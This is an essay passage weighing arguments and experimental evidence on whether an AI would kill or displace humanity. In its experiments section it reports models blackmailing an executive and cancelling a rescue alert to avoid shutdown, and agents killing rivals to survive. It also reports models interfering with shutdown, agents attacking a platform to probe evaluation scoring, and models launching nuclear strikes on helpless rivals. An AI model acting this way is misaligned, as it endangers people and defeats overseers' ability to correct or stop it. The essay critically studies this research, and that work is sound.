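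Status is the most obviously human motive in the table and a poor reason to exterminate anyone. As Heylighen describes them, pecking orders determine which animal gets first claim on scarce resources. The losers usually live on with less. A tyrant who killed all his subjects would have nobody left to rule, so an AI that wanted to dominate us would have some reason to keep us alive. Ruling out status as a motive therefore does little to weaken the case that an AI would kill everyone.

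People can also project their better qualities onto machines. Boudry criticizes the economics writer Noah Smith for hoping that AIs that had subjugated us would keep us as "well-cared-for pets", and asks why an AI would want pets at all. The same objection applies to expecting an AI to show mercy because it is much stronger than us, or to lose interest in paperclips after making a trillion. A person would get bored because people have many needs and making paperclips satisfies hardly any of them. Unless we have reason to think an AI would have similar needs, expecting it to get bored is as anthropomorphic as expecting it to hate us.

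Other reasons for restraint don't require an AI to have human feelings. An AI that left people alone because an attack would probably fail, or because it needed them to run the power stations, would be reasoning in the same way as the coffee robot. Objecting to anthropomorphism can therefore rule out some bad arguments on each side, but it can't settle whether an AI would kill people or leave them alone. That depends mostly on the risks and benefits of each option to the AI.

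### Is a single-minded maximizer a realistic mind?

Critics have also made nearly the opposite complaint, that a maximizer, an AI that gives up everything else for one goal, isn't enough like any real mind. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that if she asked you for a cup of coffee, you wouldn't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure that nobody could stop you. This can't prove that an AI wouldn't do so, since AIs may not behave like people, but people are at least one example of an intelligence that doesn't treat every request this way.

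Mitchell thinks the real model for the maximizer is the corporation, an idea she takes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. A large company pursues value for its shareholders and may do great damage along the way. Chiang was partly explaining where the fear of AI comes from, but the comparison also gives the pessimists an example, though a weak one. Companies have no bodies or survival instinct, yet they accumulate resources and lobby against laws that would close them down. But people run companies and may bring their own ambition and fear to work. Companies also depend on customers, which gives them a strong reason to keep most people alive.

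Heylighen has a more technical objection. An agent that judged every plan by a single number would have far too many plans to judge. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. If an AI writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers. Researchers call this the frame problem: an agent in a complicated world can't examine everything that might turn out to matter.

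Animals avoid the frame problem because evolution has given them many separate preferences that direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it works out the risk of poisoning. Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing what is relevant, and that they learn human values at the same time. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, because their knowledge and values are inseparable.

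He also thinks no agent could ever eliminate all obstacles, because it could never finish listing them. An AI that wanted to protect its paperclip factory would have to worry about termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds as well as people. If it replaced the wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have more rust.

Heylighen's chess example works against him. Chess programs have no goal except winning, and they have beaten the best human players for decades without examining 10⁸⁸ games. They look at a tiny fraction of the possibilities and use estimates to decide which ones are worth pursuing. So the frame problem rules out a perfect maximizer but not a very good one. Heylighen would say, correctly, that such shortcuts are easier to find in a closed world like chess. But an AI would still not need a complete list of obstacles before it noticed people, because people, unlike termites,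 can find out about its plans and try to stop them.

His claim about values also faces the objection to Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, that an AI could understand human morality without caring about it.

Heylighen is more convincing about present language models. They respond very differently in different contexts, and he expects that forcing one to evaluate everything by a single measure would make it less creative and more likely to exploit loopholes. The paperclip maximizer is probably a bad description of any system that developers would want to sell. But people have committed genocide despite having many conflicting values, and the argument for extermination still applies to an AI with many goals if those goals, taken together, give too little weight to keeping people alive.

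### What an AI could learn from human writing

Expecting human motives from AIs isn't necessarily a mistake if they learn from what people write. Language models didn't acquire jealousy or pride through natural selection, but they are trained on a great deal of writing by and about jealous and proud people.

Heylighen expects this to be mostly good for us. If you ask a language model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly add something like "morally wrong". If you ask it to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, he says, there is no chance it will suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would point that way, except perhaps the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. He thinks published writing rarely contains plans for murder or theft and usually condemns them.

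Boudry also doubts that AI will want to dominate us, but he expects human writing to have a worse influence. In his essay for Human Progress, he says that people lie and manipulate, and that a model trained on their writing can do the same, however hard its developers try to stop it. He sees this as role-play rather than a sign of lasting motives, but he thinks it is reason enough not to give today's AI agents free access to your email and bank account. Mitchell agrees that an AI that was only playing a role could do catastrophic damage.

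Boudry's description of the training data is more realistic. Human writing includes crime novels, war memoirs and admiring biographies of conquerors, as well as a century of stories in which machines turn on their makers. These stories are bad evidence about real AIs but could still affect them, because a model trained on stories about Skynet has learned how fictional AIs are expected to behave.

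Rare behaviour could also matter at a large enough scale. If people had a billion conversations a day with AIs, and an AI fell into the role of a murderous machine in one conversation out of a million, this would happen 1,000 times a day. The numbers are invented, and nearly all of these episodes would be harmless because the AI would have no means of hurting anyone. But a low rate is less reassuring when a system has many copies and real power.

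An AI trained on human writing might be more likely to resent people, but it could also pick up the slight concern for them that Christiano and Greenblatt rely on, which would make it less likely to be completely indifferent. Indifference is what would lead an AI to kill people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans, so human influence could make incidental killing less likely and deliberate killing more likely.

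Training also rewards AIs for pleasing people. Heylighen says that this makes them submissive and sometimes sycophantic, the opposite of dominant. This is true of their behaviour, but an AI could please people either because it cares about them or because they have power over it, and the difference would become important if they lost that power.

### What happened to other species

Even an AI that inherited its motives from us might not treat us well, since people have often treated weaker species badly. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their survival depends on human decisions, and ours could depend on the decisions of AIs. Boudry regards such comparisons as projection, because they model a machine on an evolved species. The comparisons can still be useful if we specify which feature of the machine each one is supposed to match.

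Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two species can't live off the same limited resource in the same way forever, because the one with even a slight advantage will eventually replace the other. If two populations start out equal and one grows 1% a year faster, it will outnumber the other by about

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

to one after a thousand years. Freitas-Groff mentions in a footnote that this resembles some arguments that humans and AIs couldn't coexist, but he says that the principle doesn't seem to have much empirical support. Similar species often survive side by side by using different food or different places. An AI doesn't eat wheat, although it might want the field for solar panels. At most, competitive exclusion supports the idea that AIs could gradually displace people wherever both needed the same things. It involves no decision to kill anyone.

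The Neanderthals are a closer comparison in some ways, because they were intelligent and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, violence, climate and small, inbred populations contributed. The two groups also interbred, and people with ancestry from outside Africa typically get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Their fate shows that an intelligent species can vanish after a similar one arrives, but it is weak evidence for deliberate extermination. Both groups were also evolved hunters competing for the same animals, a kind of rivalry that LeCun and Zador think AIs would lack.

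Habitat loss, the main threat to most land species today, is a better analogy for an indifferent AI. A farmer who clears a forest for palm oil usually has nothing against orangutans. Freitas-Groff writes that people use about half of all land, and cites an average decline of 69% since 1970 in the wildlife populations that researchers monitor. That index averages the percentage changes of large and small populations, so it doesn't mean that 69% of all wild animals have died. The analogy supports the idea that an AI could kill people incidentally, without any wish to dominate them. The fact that most species still exist is only limited reassurance, because a species can survive while most of its members die.

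People have sometimes exterminated animals on purpose. The United States government had killed off Yellowstone National Park's wolves by the 1920s, largely because they preyed on animals that people wanted to protect. People brought wolves back to the park in 1995, when far fewer Americans saw them as a threat. This loosely fits the idea that people would be in most danger from an AI of intermediate strength, but wolves, unlike people, could not build anything that threatened those who brought them back.

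Animals that are useful to people have had a different fate. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals. Cattle are in no danger of extinction because people want them, but people also decide almost everything about their lives. For humans, such control would be a form of disempowerment, and few would choose it. But the example of cattle shows that a dominant species can have reasons to increase the numbers of a species it doesn't treat as an equal.

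Freitas-Groff tries to turn comparisons like these into probabilities. He collects reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and counts how often each kind of event led to extinction. Then he averages the results, giving more weight to the comparisons he finds more informative:

| Reference class | What he counts | Average over 50 years |
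|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species lost after humans, other primates or invasive mammals appeared | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which has caused human extinction | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Serious defects in cars, medicines and other products | 2.3% |
| Present AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and others | 0.005% |

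His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages from 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. He calls the exercise rough and intends these figures as starting points for people to adjust in light of other arguments.

The figure for inventions shows how much depends on the method. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the historical rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption that avoids an estimate of exactly zero. After n inventions without an extinction, it puts the chance for the next one at

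0.5 / (n + 1)

This is about 6% with seven threatening inventions and about 0.6% with 81. His own results cover nearly the same range because he counts both individual inventions and broad categories of them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons, for example, count as one invention or several.

For species, he starts from an estimate that half of all very large animal species died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions that the others caused. Averaging over all eight lowers the figure to about 6%, and averaging over roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%. He gives half the weight to the assumption that an AI would act as slowly as a biological species and cause no extinctions in 50 years. He gives the other half to the assumption that its speed would depend on computing power,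 so it could do as much damage in that time as humans have done in their whole history.

The 6.7% is an ordinary average, which a few high numbers can raise sharply. Freitas-Groff also calculates a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the low numbers, and gets 0.5%. He doesn't claim that either is the correct way to combine the figures, so someone who accepts all of his data could defend estimates that differ by a factor of 13.

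Averaged across his classes, the expected share of humanity's resources that AIs would come to control is 16–26%, far higher than the chance of extinction. The higher figures for control come mostly from the power of governments and companies and from forecasts of automation. In the animal comparisons, newly capable species take over an average of 6.0% of resources, slightly less than the 6.7% for extinction. So anyone who finds the animal comparisons most convincing can't also use his results to argue that AIs would probably take control and leave us alive.

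By using averages, he also treats humanity as if it were a species picked at random. An AI would have little reason to notice most species, but it would notice humans because they could switch it off. His figure for large animals is too high if people would be to an AI what sparrows are to us, and too low if they would be what Neanderthals were. Freitas-Groff suspects that his species estimates are slightly low overall, partly because an AI might be able to improve itself. He adds that they could also be too high because people may get to design the AI, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like.

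## What experiments with present AI systems show

Researchers have put present AI systems in situations where harming a rival or a person would help the AI achieve its goals. Some of the results are alarming, but most come from games and invented stories in which the AI had few options, and small changes to the prompt often changed what it did. These experiments also can't test a future AI's motives.

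### Learning to remove a rival

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which two agents that couldn't read or talk played a simple video game called Gathering. Each agent got a point for every apple it collected, and new apples grew after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits removed the rival from the game for a while but earned no points.

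The agents learned by trial and error over 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each. They fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a removed rival stayed away longer.

For example, suppose ten apples grow while a removed rival is away, and aiming and firing takes the time an agent needs to pick two of them. The agent gets five apples if it shares the orchard and eight if it removes its rival. If 100 apples grow but an agent can pick only ten in that time, it gets eight by firing and ten by not firing.

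Gathering is good evidence that conflict over resources doesn't require hatred, a survival instinct or anything learned from human writing. It is much weaker evidence about extermination, because the agents had tiny neural networks, every removed rival came back, and neither agent could offer to divide the orchard. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a newer paper that reuses the game, points out that fighting wastes time and lowers the players' combined score, so the players could have gained from a deal.

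### Language models competing to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a similar world for language models, based on a 1996 simulation called Sugarscape. Eight models took turns controlling agents that moved around a grid, gathered energy and died if they ran out. The prompt told them they could share energy or "attack and kill" other agents to take theirs, but it didn't tell them to survive.

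In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with very little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

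Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of genuine survival instincts. When they added one sentence to the prompt telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They suggest that GPT-4o had taken the original situation as a real threat. But all the attack rates they report are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that they ran only six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the added sentence and in one with it, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

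Another of their tests makes a survival instinct look less likely. They told agents to fetch a treasure, which meant crossing a patch of poison that would kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half of the trials where it had no task. Perhaps the models inferred a goal from the prompt, and defaulted to staying alive when they found no other goal there.

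In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 language models in a survival simulation where agents could take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some models left it alone, some exploited it, and many behaved worse when other resources were scarce. Exploiting it is closer to incidental killing than to extermination, because the agents sought the resource and gained nothing from anyone's death. The simulation also put the agents' survival at stake from the start, so we can't tell from it whether they would care about survival in ordinary use.

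Some prompts almost instruct a model to act like a villain. One prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) lets a model choose only between following "the laws and ethics" and preserving itself, so it cannot choose a lawful way to stay in operation. The prompt then requires the model to write both the superficial thoughts that users will see and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know, which a model with no secret thoughts would have to make up.

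### Letting a person die

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment with a human victim. Its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several companies. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs.

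In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would soon kill him. An automatic alert would bring rescuers, but the model could cancel it and so avoid being replaced. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

This is the most direct evidence that a language model might let someone die because he was in its way. But Anthropic's researchers called the scenario extremely contrived. It contained a man who threatened the AI, an accident that was about to kill him, and a command that would make sure it did. A model trained on many thrillers might have predicted how such a plot would end. The scenario also involved one person who could replace the AI, so it doesn't show whether a model would kill people who posed no direct threat to it.

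However, the models may not have been just playing along with a story. In another version of the blackmail test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in only 7% of those where it said it was being tested. A model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable, but we would expect the opposite pattern if it misbehaved only because it thought nobody could get hurt.

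Newer models do much better on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeats the blackmail test and another about corporate espionage with four models, and reports no harmful action in 48 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The paper suggests that developers may now train models to refuse these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and that a real test would need harder and less familiar ones. It doesn't repeat the scenario with the trapped executive. The result is encouraging for the blackmail scenario, but we can't tell whether the models have become less willing to harm people or have only learned to recognize this test.

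### Nuclear war games

War games let researchers watch models choose between many levels of force. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated conflicts between fictional countries, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

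The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, but Payne also reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war.

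No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, though losing players sometimes used less force. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline but won 75% when there was one, because it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons as defeat approached. This resembles the worry that an AI might attack because people were about to build a rival. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

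In every game where one country was rising and the other declining, Payne found players arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. This seems to confirm Fearon's theory of preventive war, but the scenario's wording may have prompted Claude to argue this way. One of its explanations mentions that the scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, comes closest to asking whether an AI would destroy a rival that it could easily control. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons. Its rival, Beta, has none and can't retaliate. After nine rounds that Touchent wrote in advance, the model chooses how much pressure to apply in the last round, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a nuclear strike that eliminates Beta). In one scenario Alpha already controls 55% of a disputed resource and Beta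 only 10%, so Alpha will win whether it launches or not. Touchent ran this scenario 30 times for each of nine models in each of four languages. These are the shares of runs in which they launched anyway:

| Model | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% |
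| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% |

In one of the English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that launching had no downside and "eliminates all residual risk". The same reasoning would lead a very powerful and completely indifferent AI to kill people who could barely threaten it. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent can't establish that the moral language caused the restraint, but the pattern fits the earlier point that even a slight preference for sparing people could outweigh a tiny risk.

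The main objection is that Touchent's prompt leaves out everything that would make a nuclear strike wrong. It calls the exercise an academic simulation, says that Alpha's leaders expect the model to "WIN", and doesn't mention that anyone lives in Beta. Someone playing a board game might also take a guaranteed win without being any more likely to commit genocide. Touchent framed the exercise as a game because several models refused to answer when asked about a nuclear strike directly.

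A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had very different results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In half of its 151 scenarios, the models advised how far a real nuclear-armed country should escalate a crisis, choosing among five options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers.

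GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies, and it looks peaceful or violent depending on which one is cited. It destroyed a helpless rival in every English run of Touchent's scenario, hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, and used tactical nuclear weapons in every Payne game that had a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues asked models each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they were advising North Korea, compared with 10% when they were advising the United States.

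Jensen and colleagues also caution that their multiple-choice questions leave out actions such as conditional negotiation. They reran some questions and let the models reject the listed answers and propose something else. On arms control, all 14 responses that took this option proposed conditional cooperation. A test that offers only cooperation or refusal may therefore make models look less willing to bargain than they are. However, Payne's players had many concessions available and ignored them.

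Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games between AIs provide evidence about AIs but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That limitation doesn't matter here, since the question is what AIs would do. Their more serious objection is that a model that escalates may be reproducing what strategists write. Writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat, and countries exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The model might therefore behave differently in a conflict very unlike the Cold War.

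### A lasting motive, a role or a task?

If these models had a lasting wish to survive or to eliminate rivals, it should appear whether they reason in English or Japanese, and one extra sentence should make little difference. The results vary too much with these changes to suggest such a wish. This doesn't rule out such a motive in every model, but none of these experiments gives good evidence of one.

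In tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, but how often they did so varied greatly with the wording of their instructions. Boudry had claimed in an essay for Human Progress that language models don't care whether anyone interrupts them, and a reader cited these results against him. Boudry replied that the models were role-playing, and that a model which resists in one context and complies in another has no overarching goal of staying alive. The reader answered that Boudry's claim can be false even if a model has no stable drive. If we say that a model "cares" about finishing a task, we should also say that it cares about avoiding shutdown when it acts to prevent shutdown in order to finish that task.

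The reader has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about what the models do. Role-play explains why the models' behaviour depends so much on the wording, but Boudry and Mitchell both accept that it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Boudry doubts only that a role-playing AI could take over the world against determined human resistance, because that would require long-term planning and goals that stayed the same across contexts.

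Narrow pursuit of a task explains more of the results than a survival instinct or role-play does. Touchent told the models to win, and most won in the surest way available. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up its life for the treasure. The same explanation may apply outside the laboratory. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an evaluation was scoring them, though investigators can only infer such a motive from what agents did and wrote.

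The behavior in these experiments is closer to that of a robot that resists being switched off so it can fetch coffee than to that of Skynet, which sets out to destroy humanity. But an AI that harms people because of its task may stop when the task ends or somebody changes the instructions. The argument for extermination depends on the AI having a goal that lasts long enough to make a permanent victory worthwhile.

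*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and rates the evidence that AIs tend towards self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports this but has serious flaws. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the danger is unlikely. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which may not be a good guide to more capable ones.

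### The choice nobody has tested

No experiment has given an AI a choice between killing people, containing them and bargaining with them when it believed it could win. Touchent's models could destroy a rival or keep it under pressure, but they couldn't make a deal, and they were advising a country in a game. Payne's players could make concessions or start a nuclear war, but they were also acting as national leaders and had nothing of their own to gain. The models in Anthropic's scenario had something of their own at stake, but cancelling the alert would have removed only one executive. They had no prospect of defeating humanity and no reason to consider what to do with the survivors.

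This gap would be difficult to fill safely, because the experiment would need an AI that believes it can defeat humanity. If the AI is mistaken, the researchers have probably deceived it, and a capable AI may notice and behave well for the test. If it is right, nobody should run the experiment. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

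Researchers could still test parts of the question, for example by extending Gathering so that an agent could permanently remove its rival, fence it into part of the orchard or trade apples with it. By varying the effort needed to build a fence and the chance that an attack would fail, they could find out whether learning agents choose removal only when it involves the least effort and risk. The experiment would test the reasoning about effort and risk, but not how much weight a language model gives to human welfare.
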